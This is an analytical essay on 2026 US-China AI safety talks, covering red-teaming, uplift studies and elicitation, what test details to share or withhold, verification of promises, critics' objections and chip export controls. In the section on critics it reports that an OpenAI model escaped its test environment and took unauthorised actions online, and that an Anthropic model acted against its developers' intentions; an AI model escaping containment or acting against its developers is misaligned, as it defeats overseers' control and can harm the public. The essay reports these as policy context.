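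Besides red-teaming, Bucknall and colleagues list three common methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. A human uplift study measures how much better people do a task with the model's help than without it. An agent evaluation checks whether the model can carry out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.

All of these can miss a danger if the testers don't draw out the model's full ability. A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, or only that nobody prompted it in the right way. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Testers therefore spend much of their effort on elicitation, which means finding the instructions and tools that bring out what a model can do.

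Singer thinks the two countries could safely discuss how to structure red teams. He does not go into detail, but useful questions might include which specialists a team needs, how long it should have to test a model before release, whether it should also test a version without safeguards, and who can delay the release if the team finds a serious problem. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) also consider several related subjects fairly safe, including risk assessments before release, audits by outside organisations and restrictions on a model after release. They were writing about unofficial meetings, but the same information would be no more sensitive in an official one.

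Singer thinks neither country should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology, where the same facts can be used for medicine or weapons. He wants the US government to work closely with AI companies so that officials don't accidentally reveal intellectual property or national security information, but to remember that the companies have their own interests.

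MacCarthy and Schonander would also exclude access to American models from the agenda. They report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. They acknowledge that access might help Chinese institutions defend their networks, but think granting it is politically impossible in Washington.

### An example: help with biological weapons

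Suppose a company wants to know whether its model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Testers could recruit a hundred people without laboratory experience and give them a harmless task that requires some of the same skills. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the model. If 5 of the 50 people without the model succeed and 15 of the 50 with it do, the success rate rises from 10% to 30%, an uplift of 20 percentage points. Before the study, the company would decide how large an uplift should lead it to add safeguards or delay the release.

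Because a study like this is slow and a harmless task can't show everything, the company would also ask biologists to question the model directly about dangerous work and grade its answers. That part of the test contains material that could help someone make a weapon.

The table sorts the parts of such a test using Singer's limits and warnings from Bucknall and colleagues and from Guest and Williams about what tests can reveal.

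| Part of the test | Could share | Should withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The kind of user and the broad type of help that the test covers | The organisms and methods that worry the testers most |
| Human study | The number of participants, how testers choose and compare them, and how long they have | Details of any task that comes close to real weapons work |
| Questions for the model | How experts write questions and check one another's work | The questions and the correct answers |
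| Elicitation | The principle that testers must look for the model's best performance | The prompts and techniques that work |
| Scoring | How graders avoid bias, and how large an uplift calls for action | The model's dangerous answers, and results for unreleased models |
| Response | Who receives the results and who can stop a release | Details of safeguards that would help someone get around them |

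Chinese testers who received only the middle column would still have to write their own questions and find their own biologists. But they would avoid some mistakes, such as running a study without a comparison group or testing only a model that refuses to answer. If both countries measured uplift the same way, they could also more easily compare how serious their findings are.

Some information is hard to classify as safe or unsafe to share. Guest and Williams warn that if a company reveals it has started red-teaming for a particular dangerous ability, others may conclude that its models are close to having it. Sharing a scoring method is also riskier if the test questions are included, because a developer who wanted a dangerous model could use the complete test to measure progress. It may be technically possible to share more. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early experiments suggest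 that testers can run an evaluation in a secure environment that keeps the test data private. One country might then run the other's test on its own model without seeing the questions, although both would have to trust the environment.

### Whether the exchange would leak know-how

One objection to technical cooperation is that many methods that make a model safer can also make it more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) sets out this objection in the most detail, although RAND favours some engagement with Chinese experts. A test of how well a model attacks computer networks could help a developer train a model to attack them. Training a model to give answers that people rate highly can teach it American values or Communist Party ideology. Research into the inner workings of models has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would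 be especially useful to Chinese companies short of advanced chips.

RAND also compares safety technology to seat belts and brakes, which might let a Chinese organisation "drive faster and more dangerously". An army would be more willing to use a model it could control, even if the model was still not very reliable. Similarly, American officials once decided against giving Pakistan permissive action links because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness.

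Sheehan accepts that testing for a dangerous ability can be close to learning how to build it. He would share only techniques that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he argues, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. If technical exchanges seemed too risky, officials could discuss broader approaches to testing. He adds that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power, and may make some of the next breakthroughs in testing. RAND agrees that they would probably discover most of the same secrets eventually, but thinks that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up.

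The history of nuclear cooperation gives Sheehan some support. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, disputes the common American belief that China's nuclear weapons programme succeeded mainly through imitation and theft. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, before its scientists began visiting American laboratories in the 1970s. Hecker credits cooperation with helping China build a modern nuclear regulator and guard its nuclear materials better. He knows the subject well from many years in the American nuclear weapons complex, but he is defending a kind of exchange he believes in. The early tests also can't show how much China's later weapons gained from contact with foreign science.

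Sheehan's reply holds for how testing is organised, but not for every test. Bucknall and colleagues, who include Singer, judge that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on shared protocols, and on ways to verify claims about AI systems, than on evaluations. Singer's main proposal is about evaluations, but the structure of a red team is closer to a protocol than to a test, and the prompting methods he would withhold are among those that Bucknall and colleagues consider particularly sensitive. These limits answer most of the objection, but it would apply again if officials began to exchange complete tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

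Sheehan's percentages are less helpful for deciding difficult cases. They are illustrative, and nobody can reliably calculate such figures before sharing a technique. The gain in capability would also depend on who received the technique and what they already knew. Officials would need specialists to judge each item, and the specialists who know most about it often work for the companies whose secrets are at stake.

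Moving to broader topics does not fully answer the point about brakes either, since RAND says some non-technical exchanges could have the same effect. The danger varies with the subject. Training a model to refuse to help make a pathogen does not make it more useful to an army, whereas training it to write code with fewer defects makes it more useful to almost everyone. MacCarthy and Schonander nevertheless include reliability in their short list. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found common ground on reliability, among other subjects. They collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, so the American side may have changed since. If the overlap remains, the two governments could find it easy to agree on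 reliability, even though safety and capability are especially hard to separate there.

Limiting the talks to the safest material would reduce their value, because much of it is already public. Chinese researchers can already read the frameworks in which AI companies describe how they will respond to growing risks. The talks would add practical experience that is harder to find in published documents, such as which tests wasted months or why a red team missed something. Americans could learn from the talks too. China requires companies to register and test their models, and Sheehan thinks the United States could borrow parts of that system without its censorship. RAND points to incident reporting, which all three Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required in some form.

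### What the talks could reveal

Some former American officials think the main benefit is what the United States would learn about China. Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chow reports that she also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. On this view, the talks would be worthwhile even if they produced no agreement. Beijing would probably be less forthcoming if it thought this was Washington's purpose.

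Sheehan writes that without any information, leaders will assume the other country is sacrificing safety to win the race. Americans can't rely on Chinese officials' word that they take a risk "very seriously", but follow-up questions often show whether the Chinese side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. The answers don't prove that China will act, but they help American officials estimate what it might do.

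Better information might ease the race less than he hopes. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that Silicon Valley leaders often cite China as the reason they can't stop, even though the strongest pressure seems to come from one another. Reassurance about Chinese companies would not reduce the pressure they put on each other.

The nuclear exchanges show that a visitor can learn a lot while knowing little about his hosts. At a dinner in Washington in 1979, Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told the Chinese physicist Wang Ganchang that he was interested in "defense science". He did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb. The dinner led to an invitation, and Agnew became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Hecker describes how Agnew walked through the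 tunnels and took home pieces of rock, which Los Alamos wanted to analyse because the type of ground affects the seismic signal from an underground explosion.

Information would flow in both directions in AI talks too. If American officials asked about one kind of cyberattack, Chinese officials could infer that an unreleased American model had become good at it. Guest and Williams add that researchers' formal models of technology races give conflicting results on whether such disclosures make a race more dangerous.

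How much either side learns will depend heavily on whether specialists attend, because Bessent and He Lifeng probably can't tell a serious account of a red-team exercise from a rehearsed one.

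## The case that the talks will do little or do harm

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the talks. Some think that the two countries distrust each other too much to agree on anything important, and that neither could check whether the other was keeping a promise about software. Others expect China to use the talks to buy time or soften American policy. A third group wants diplomacy but considers these talks far too limited to address the danger, or objects that only two governments take part. Commentators often treat these criticisms as a single argument, although evidence for one can count against another.

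### Distrust, and promises nobody can check

Four days before the White House announced the dialogue, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington published *AI Safety*, a set of short forecasts that little would come of Xi's visit (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026). James Lewis said that none of China's past commitments had "particularly come to fruition". Elly Rostoum thought neither side had much appetite for cooperating on cybersecurity. Kevin Allison thought the two governments meant different things by "risk", because Beijing's overriding concern was to protect the Communist Party. He expected at most "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks".

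The governments then announced a dialogue and an incident channel, almost exactly Allison's best case. Bessent was already talking about an incident line that day, so the forecast was fairly safe, but the pessimists were right about how far the two sides would go.

Distrust is just as strong in Beijing. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), which favours a deal, describes an exchange with a counterpart there who was told that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Kimmel, the former diplomat who polled experts on the talks, thinks China may see proposals for a large AI deal as a covert way to contain it. He points out that China seems to be building up its nuclear forces to match America's instead of negotiating limits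 while it is behind, and he expects it to treat AI the same way.

Critics also point to an agreement from Xi's 2015 visit to Washington, in which the two governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to help their own companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. A company might prove that hackers in China had copied its designs, but its government would also have to show that Beijing knew and that the purpose was commercial. Neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Rostoum also doubts that the agreement could ever have been enforced.

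Promises about AI would be even harder to check. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can count the missiles. But a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy in hours and run in any suitable data centre. The owner can also change how the model behaves with a little more training, so the version inspectors test may differ from the one an army uses later the same day. To rule this out, inspectors would need access to computers that hold commercial and military secrets, which could expose those secrets.

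The difficulty depends on the promise, as the examples in the table show.

| Promise | What the other country could check | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| To test every frontier model before release | Published results, and the model itself if its weights are public | Whether the developer looked hard for dangerous abilities and reported what it found |
| To keep a dangerous model off the market | Whether the model goes on sale | Whether an army or intelligence agency uses it in secret |
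| To limit the size of training runs | Large data centres, their electricity use and some purchases of chips | What the chips are computing |
| To keep humans involved in military decisions | Published doctrine | The software in the weapon, and how long the officer has to decide |
| To report serious incidents | Incidents that cross the border or reach the press | Everything else |

Open-weight models are the easiest to check, because American testers can download a Chinese company's model and test it themselves. Computing power is the next most promising thing to check, because training a frontier model takes many chips and much electricity. Kimmel describes an ambitious proposal called Plan A, in which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He doubts that China would accept the necessary openness. A declaration would also show only how much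 computing power a country had, not whether it was training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather.

The best reply is that supporters want talks that don't depend on promises. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a "modest, non-negotiated exchange" of technical practices instead of anything resembling arms control. Each side could check much of what it received by using it. If Chinese experts recommend a testing method, American testers can try it and see whether it finds problems that their own method missed. If Chinese officials warn of a flaw in a widely used program, engineers can look for the flaw. The information could be useful even if the person supplying it had bad motives.

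The weak point in this reply is that if China reports no incidents for a year, American officials can't tell whether there were none or whether nobody passed them on. The reply also offers no defense of the larger commitments. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent reported in November would be nearly impossible to check, even if Beijing confirmed it.

Emily Otto, another CEPA contributor, puts more weight on self-interest. She thinks either country would try frantically to stop an AI system that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction, whatever its rival was doing. A promise that each side would want to keep anyway needs less checking. But she assumes that a government would notice the danger in time, and that the company involved would tell it. She also wants the United States to lead by example with two steps that don't need China's agreement: forbidding its AI companies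 to fully automate their research, and keeping the networks used to train and test advanced models off the internet.

Critics would have a stronger case if the incident channel opened and one government then learned of a serious accident in the other country from the press or its spies. Their case would be weaker if safety tests proved reproducible. American testers could check this now, without a treaty or a meeting, by repeating a Chinese company's published safety tests on an open-weight model and comparing the results. Neither Kimmel nor Rostoum addresses whether the 2015 agreement reduced hacking before it lapsed. If it did, even for a year or two, it would be a better precedent for the talks, despite being unenforceable.

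### Whether talking helps China

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has argued that even a short delay could do harm. At a Hudson Institute event in June, he imagined an AI model that could find holes in software. If the United States had the model six days before China, Americans could use that time to plug their own holes. If China had it first, it could use those holes to attack. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said at the same event that the country must not lose the AI race to its "biggest adversary". *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes both men's remarks.

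The event was about export controls, and neither is quoted there on the government talks, which had not yet begun, so this is not evidence that they oppose the dialogue. Their argument still matters to it, because if six days are worth so much, anything that slows American policy by months would be a serious loss.

Kimmel describes how hawks think the talks could do harm. Long negotiations tend to delay changes to the status quo, which China wants to keep in some areas. Beijing could attend every session, look like a responsible power and put off binding rules while giving up very little. American officials who had invested in the dialogue might then hesitate to impose a restriction that could end it, even if no Chinese official asked them to hold back.

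An expert in NOTUS's *What Will Be the Main Long-Term Impact of the Trump-Xi Summit?* makes a similar complaint about the whole relationship. The expert writes that Washington was deciding company by company which American and allied firms could use the most advanced American models, but was "doing nothing to stop China from acquiring the tools" to build its own. In the expert's view, the United States had great leverage because China relied on American technology and the dollar, but chose to extend a détente instead of using it.

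Some members of Congress would rather not leave export controls to the president. In a television interview in November, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, discussed Trump's Asia trip and called for a bipartisan export control law, according to the committee's *ICYMI* (2026). Such a law could leave a president with less to concede in any talks.

Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, the Heritage Foundation's analysis of the May summit, does not discuss the agreement to hold AI talks, though the conservative think tank might be expected to criticize it. He lists AI with cars, batteries and biotechnology as industries in which Chinese investment could threaten American security. He concludes that the United States won its trade deals "without compromising" national security and did not have to open sensitive sectors to China.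 He is not optimistic about Beijing, however. He expects Chinese hacking to continue, and mentions that the American delegation had orders to dispose of every gift and purchase from the trip.

This is modest evidence that diplomacy had not softened American policy by June. It doesn't cover the later sessions, and Harding may have left out the AI talks because he thought them unimportant.

Events since then give supporters a better answer. The new chip restrictions of 16 November came three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, so the prospect of talks did not prevent them. Delay also helps China only if the United States would otherwise have acted, and American companies are not waiting for the dialogue to build their next models. The clearest recent softening of export controls, the one-year suspension agreed at Busan, came in October 2025, when there were no AI talks, and is better explained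 by rare earths and the trade truce.

Even so, nobody outside the government can count the restrictions that officials considered and dropped. Before the September summit, Kimmel answered the hawks by arguing that disputes over export controls belonged in the economic channels, where officials already discussed them, which would leave the AI talks free to address shared dangers. That answer is less convincing now that the governments have held the New York session inside the main economic channel.

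Congress is divided on this. Two days before the New York session, House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats published *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). After the midterms, Virginia Democrat James Walkinshaw said that the Chinese Communist Party was no keener than Americans to see "rogue AI agents hacking their systems" (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026). If he is right, China could benefit from the talks without the United States losing anything.

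Testimony or a leaked memo showing that officials had shelved a restriction to protect the dialogue would be strong evidence for the hawks. It would also be strong evidence if the administration campaigned against new export control legislation for the same reason, or if Chinese officials asked technical questions over several sessions and answered none. Further American restrictions while the sessions continued would weaken the hawks' case, as would a Chinese report of an accident that embarrassed Beijing.

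### Too small for the danger

Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, wants more diplomacy than the two governments have attempted. He contrasts the red carpet, tea and state dinner of Xi's September visit with what AI companies were reporting in the same few days. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after one escaped from its test environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic reported that its newest model showed misaligned behaviour, acting against its developers' intentions, at least 1.5 percent of the time. Companies across the industry were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

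The heads of several AI companies were in Washington that week, but only as dinner guests. Prescott argues that if the companies themselves are warning about AI, national leaders should be able to act. He writes that people will remember the summit as "a fatal blunder" if something worse happens before leaders act.

The speed of AI development makes his criticism harder to answer. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, observe that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with it. After agreeing to talk, the two governments took four months to hold a discussion in New York, which lasted part of a day, and nobody has reported a separate session since. At that pace, the models that worried officials in May could be long out of date before the two sides agree on what counts as an "incident".

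Some companies had also begun to act without waiting for governments. In September, Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI was cutting back too, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A company in that position can slow down only while it believes its lead is safe. Talks that gave it reliable information about Chinese plans could lengthen the slowdown, but the September texts commit the governments only to exchange views.

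Supporters answer that only small steps are possible. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI in their competition with each other, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts thought modest measures could lead to deeper diplomacy as the technology spread. Prescott partly agrees, writing that some kind of understanding could reduce the risk, "even in parallel", which is the modest approach Sheehan recommends. Prescott mainly criticizes leaders for not having done even that much.

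But a small step leads to a larger one only if somebody follows it up, and nobody did after Geneva. If 2027 brings regular sessions with technical staff, a shared definition of a serious incident and at least one common test, supporters will have a good case that starting small was right. Another year of summits at which the leaders say friendly things about guardrails would support Prescott's view. Events since he wrote favour that view, because the Shenzhen summit added spoken assurances but no published agreement on AI.

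### Two governments deciding for everyone

Several critics object to who takes part in the talks more than to what the talks cover. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, argues that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or in how governments control it. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, concludes from the September visit that neither country intends to slow down and that everyone else, Europe included, "is not part of the conversation".

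The objection is partly about fairness. A hospital in a country with no AI industry can lose its records to a rogue agent built in California or Hangzhou, but that country's government has no seat at the talks. The objection is also practical, because if Washington and Beijing warned only each other about a flaw in software used worldwide, other countries would stay exposed and not know there was anything to fix.

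Washington may be about to reduce other countries' choices further. China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. In the letter, the department would tell them that joining China's new AI organisation would exclude them from the American-led coalition. Kazakhstan, which has important minerals, had joined both sides. A government that must choose between the two blocs can't easily mediate between them or insist that they be accountable to anyone else.

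Singer ends his pre-summit article for the Carnegie Endowment with the best reply to the worry that two governments are settling the world's AI rules. He agrees that the conversation must become global, but thinks the United States and China have to "build the foundation for everyone else". Companies in those two countries make most of the strongest models, and other governments have little power over how those models are trained. The two governments have also agreed on less than this worry implies, and the September texts impose nothing on third countries.

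Two wider efforts in November gave some idea of the alternatives. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text on the Dutch government's website, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A day after the meeting, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies. Bessent took part in the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

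The signatories promised much more than Washington and Beijing had in September. They committed to a common framework for testing frontier models, publishing findings that are not sensitive, and sharing information about serious incidents. The companies also promised to build in ways to shut down their models, but they need to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth.

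The signatories have promised a public collection of test results and tools, which might include their red-teaming procedures. China did not sign, but its testers could read the collection as easily as anyone else and get from it some of what American supporters of the talks want to offer in private.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to involve every country. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he urged governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that companies should be held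 accountable for their AI systems, as manufacturers are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Guterres's proposal answers the complaint about fairness, but it is unlikely to succeed while Trump rejects any global scheme to control AI. The Paris Call's signatories already include two leading American developers, but it does not cover Chinese companies. Neither effort can yet replace talks between the two governments. Both could complement the talks if Washington and Beijing shared their warnings with other countries and their testing methods with the wider groups. If the two governments kept both to themselves, the critics would be right that the talks exclude other countries.

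### Where the criticisms conflict

Prescott wants the two governments to restrain the technology, while the congressional hawks Banks and Mast want the United States to win the race and would probably object to a binding limit on American models. If the talks disappoint Prescott because they restrain nobody, they can't also hold America back.

The view that agreement is impossible is hard to reconcile with the fear that China will gain from it, because China cannot exploit an agreement that is never made. Both arguments can be right only if the United States keeps an unverifiable promise while China breaks it, or holds back its own restrictions for the sake of talks that lead nowhere. Hawks who use both arguments need evidence of one or the other, and the restrictions of 16 November are evidence against the second.

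Verification would also be a problem for a global framework. Including more countries would make the framework fairer, but it would not make hidden models easier to find. If Washington can't check a Chinese promise about a secret model, a UN body couldn't either without access that both governments would probably refuse. Guterres recognises the need and has asked the Security Council for common methods to verify risks, but those methods still have to be developed.

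The complaint about exclusion contains a similar tension. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman calls the Shenzhen meeting of Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling", and says nothing significant was agreed. If he is right, smaller nations were not shut out of any significant decision there. His worry still makes sense, because those nations already depend on the powerful ones and have to live with an unregulated race whether the leaders choose it or merely fail to prevent it. But his worry is then a reason to want Washington and Beijing to agree on more, provided other countries get a say in the result.

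## Whether chip controls can be kept out of the talks

AI safety is hard to keep separate from chip disputes when the same officials handle both. In November Bessent's department helped write a new chip restriction that took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### What the controls cover and what gets through

To train a frontier model, a company runs huge amounts of text and other data through it and keeps adjusting the model's parameters. This takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The company then needs more chips to run the model, because every answer takes computing power, and an agent that works for hours uses far more than a chatbot answering one question. A developer with weaker chips can use more of them, but this takes more money, electricity and time.

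The United States has limited China's access to the best chips since October 2022 and has widened the limits intermittently, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It has also worked with allies, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, to restrict China's access to chipmaking machines. The think tank American Action Forum notes that in 2026 the administration went beyond hardware and restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

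Some American chips can still be sold legally to China. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, and began reviewing each application under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the computing power exported may not exceed half of what goes to American customers, and buyers must keep the chips from military users. Fudan University adds that the US government takes a share of the revenue and that the chips must pass through the United States for testing. The testing has made Chinese officials worry about tampering.

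During the May summit, Reuters reported that the department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 H200s each. The approvals allowed up to about 750,000 chips in total, but hardly any arrived. In September, Stan reported that Chinese customs was still blocking them. In November, Bessent attributed "a paucity of orders" to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to Lawder and Chiacu.

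The Fudan researchers write that Chinese chips made up more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, and DeepSeek's V4 model can run on Huawei chips. But the shipment figure doesn't account for how powerful the chips were. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

Chinese companies got around this weakness by renting chips abroad. Until November, they could legally rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The chips never entered China, and BIS does not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Wise, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring.

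### The chips-for-safety bargain

Singer describes a possible trade he calls "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. He wants Washington to reject it, as it did in 2024. Thorbecke also argues that governments should not trade chip access for promises about risks that cross borders.

Neither discusses the objections in detail, but some are easy to infer. China would still have the chips if it later dropped its commitments, and American officials might not find out. More chips would help Chinese companies build the powerful models that worry Washington. Trading chips for commitments could also encourage Beijing to withhold safety measures it would otherwise have taken for its own protection.

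There is still a case for the bargain, because some safety measures would require large sacrifices from China. If Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models, for example, they would lose much of their appeal to developers abroad, and Beijing seems unlikely to agree to that without getting something in return. The Fudan researchers called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity", presumably because officials can count licences and shipments. But they expected slow, issue-by-issue consultations on chips and did not propose a swap.

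MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, would relax the controls for a different reason. He calls them "a policy of the past" and argues that Chinese authorities don't want to depend on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. They would rather accept a temporary gap in capability while Huawei and others catch up. On this view the controls only speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency, so the United States would lose little by easing them.

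The H200 case partly supports him, since Beijing passed up hundreds of thousands of chips that were better than most of its own. But these were second-tier chips offered under conditions Beijing disliked, and Chinese companies kept renting the best ones overseas. When Washington moved to stop that, two Chinese ministries protested within a day, which suggests that American computing power still mattered to China.

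A Brookings report cited by the Fudan researchers found that chip controls may restrict China's computing power in the short term but speed up the development of a domestic supply chain later. Someone who expects the most consequential advances in AI within two or three years will care more about the short term, while someone who expects them in fifteen years has more reason to agree with MacCarthy.

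His argument also weakens the case for a bargain. If Beijing doesn't want American chips, Washington can't buy much with them.

### What happened to the talks in 2026

The year offers a rough test of whether the two governments can keep safety apart from their technology disputes.

| Date | Event | What followed in the talks |
|---|---|---|
| January | BIS opens H200 sales to case-by-case review | No official channel existed at the time |
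| Before the May summit | White House memorandum accuses Chinese actors of distillation | The presidents agreed to hold talks |
| 14 May | Reports of H200 approvals for about ten Chinese buyers | China confirmed the dialogue on 19 May |
| 31 May | BIS confirms that chip controls cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | New York session on 20 September |
| 21 July | Bessent says Chinese companies built models on American ones | New York session on 20 September |
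| 16 to 19 November | BIS issues the remote-access rule, which takes effect | The presidents discussed AI on 19 November; no report of a separate session |

There is little evidence that the May approvals were a concession in return for talks, though they look the most like one because the reports came out in the same week as the agreement. Washington had changed the licensing policy four months earlier, chip controls were at most a minor topic at the summit, and no official has connected the approvals to the dialogue.

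Two weeks later Washington moved the other way with its guidance of 31 May, which confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they were, according to CM Trade Law (2026). The dialogue started later than Bessent had predicted, but nobody has publicly blamed the guidance for the delay.

#### Distillation

Distillation undermines the chip controls because copying another model's abilities takes less computing power than developing them. In its memorandum, the White House alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, and called for companies and government agencies to share intelligence about them. On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published a report warning that distillation, rented chips and other loopholes could bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones.

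None of this stopped the two governments from agreeing to talk, but it could limit what they talk about. Testers learn most about a model by questioning it at length, which is also how a rival would distil it. American companies trying to block such questioning from China will be reluctant to make an exception for Chinese testers.

#### The remote-access rule

The November rule was the hardest test because it closed a route that Chinese companies relied on and because BIS released it on 16 November, as Trump left for Asia.

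Since BIS does not treat renting as an export, the rule controls the chips in the data centre instead. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure BIS uses to compare chips. An H200 scores nearly 16,000 based on Nvidia's published speeds, so about 760 would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster into several small ones on paper.

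Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports.

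A scandal had made action more urgent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" the next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also asked Washington to return to consultation. In these reports, neither ministry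 threatened to suspend the AI dialogue.

In May, Kenton Thibaut suggested in the Atlantic Council's *What did Trump and Xi accomplish?* (2026) that Beijing tolerated the existing controls partly because it expected no sudden, sweeping escalation. The November rule came close to such an escalation, yet the summit went ahead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. The next day Bessent said that the understanding he had reported on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

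The rule may still have damaged the talks. On 13 November MacCarthy wrote that technical discussions were due before the presidents met, and predicted that the dialogue would survive tighter controls. He was answering Thorbecke, who thought that the Nvidia scandal had extinguished "already faint hopes" for cooperation. The presidents did discuss AI, as MacCarthy expected, but nobody has reported the technical discussions. China may have called them off in protest, or officials may not have been ready, and the public evidence does not favour either explanation.

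#### The bills in Congress

Congress could make the controls harder to relax. MacCarthy reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contains three relevant measures. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. House leaders of both parties seemed to support such measures in November.

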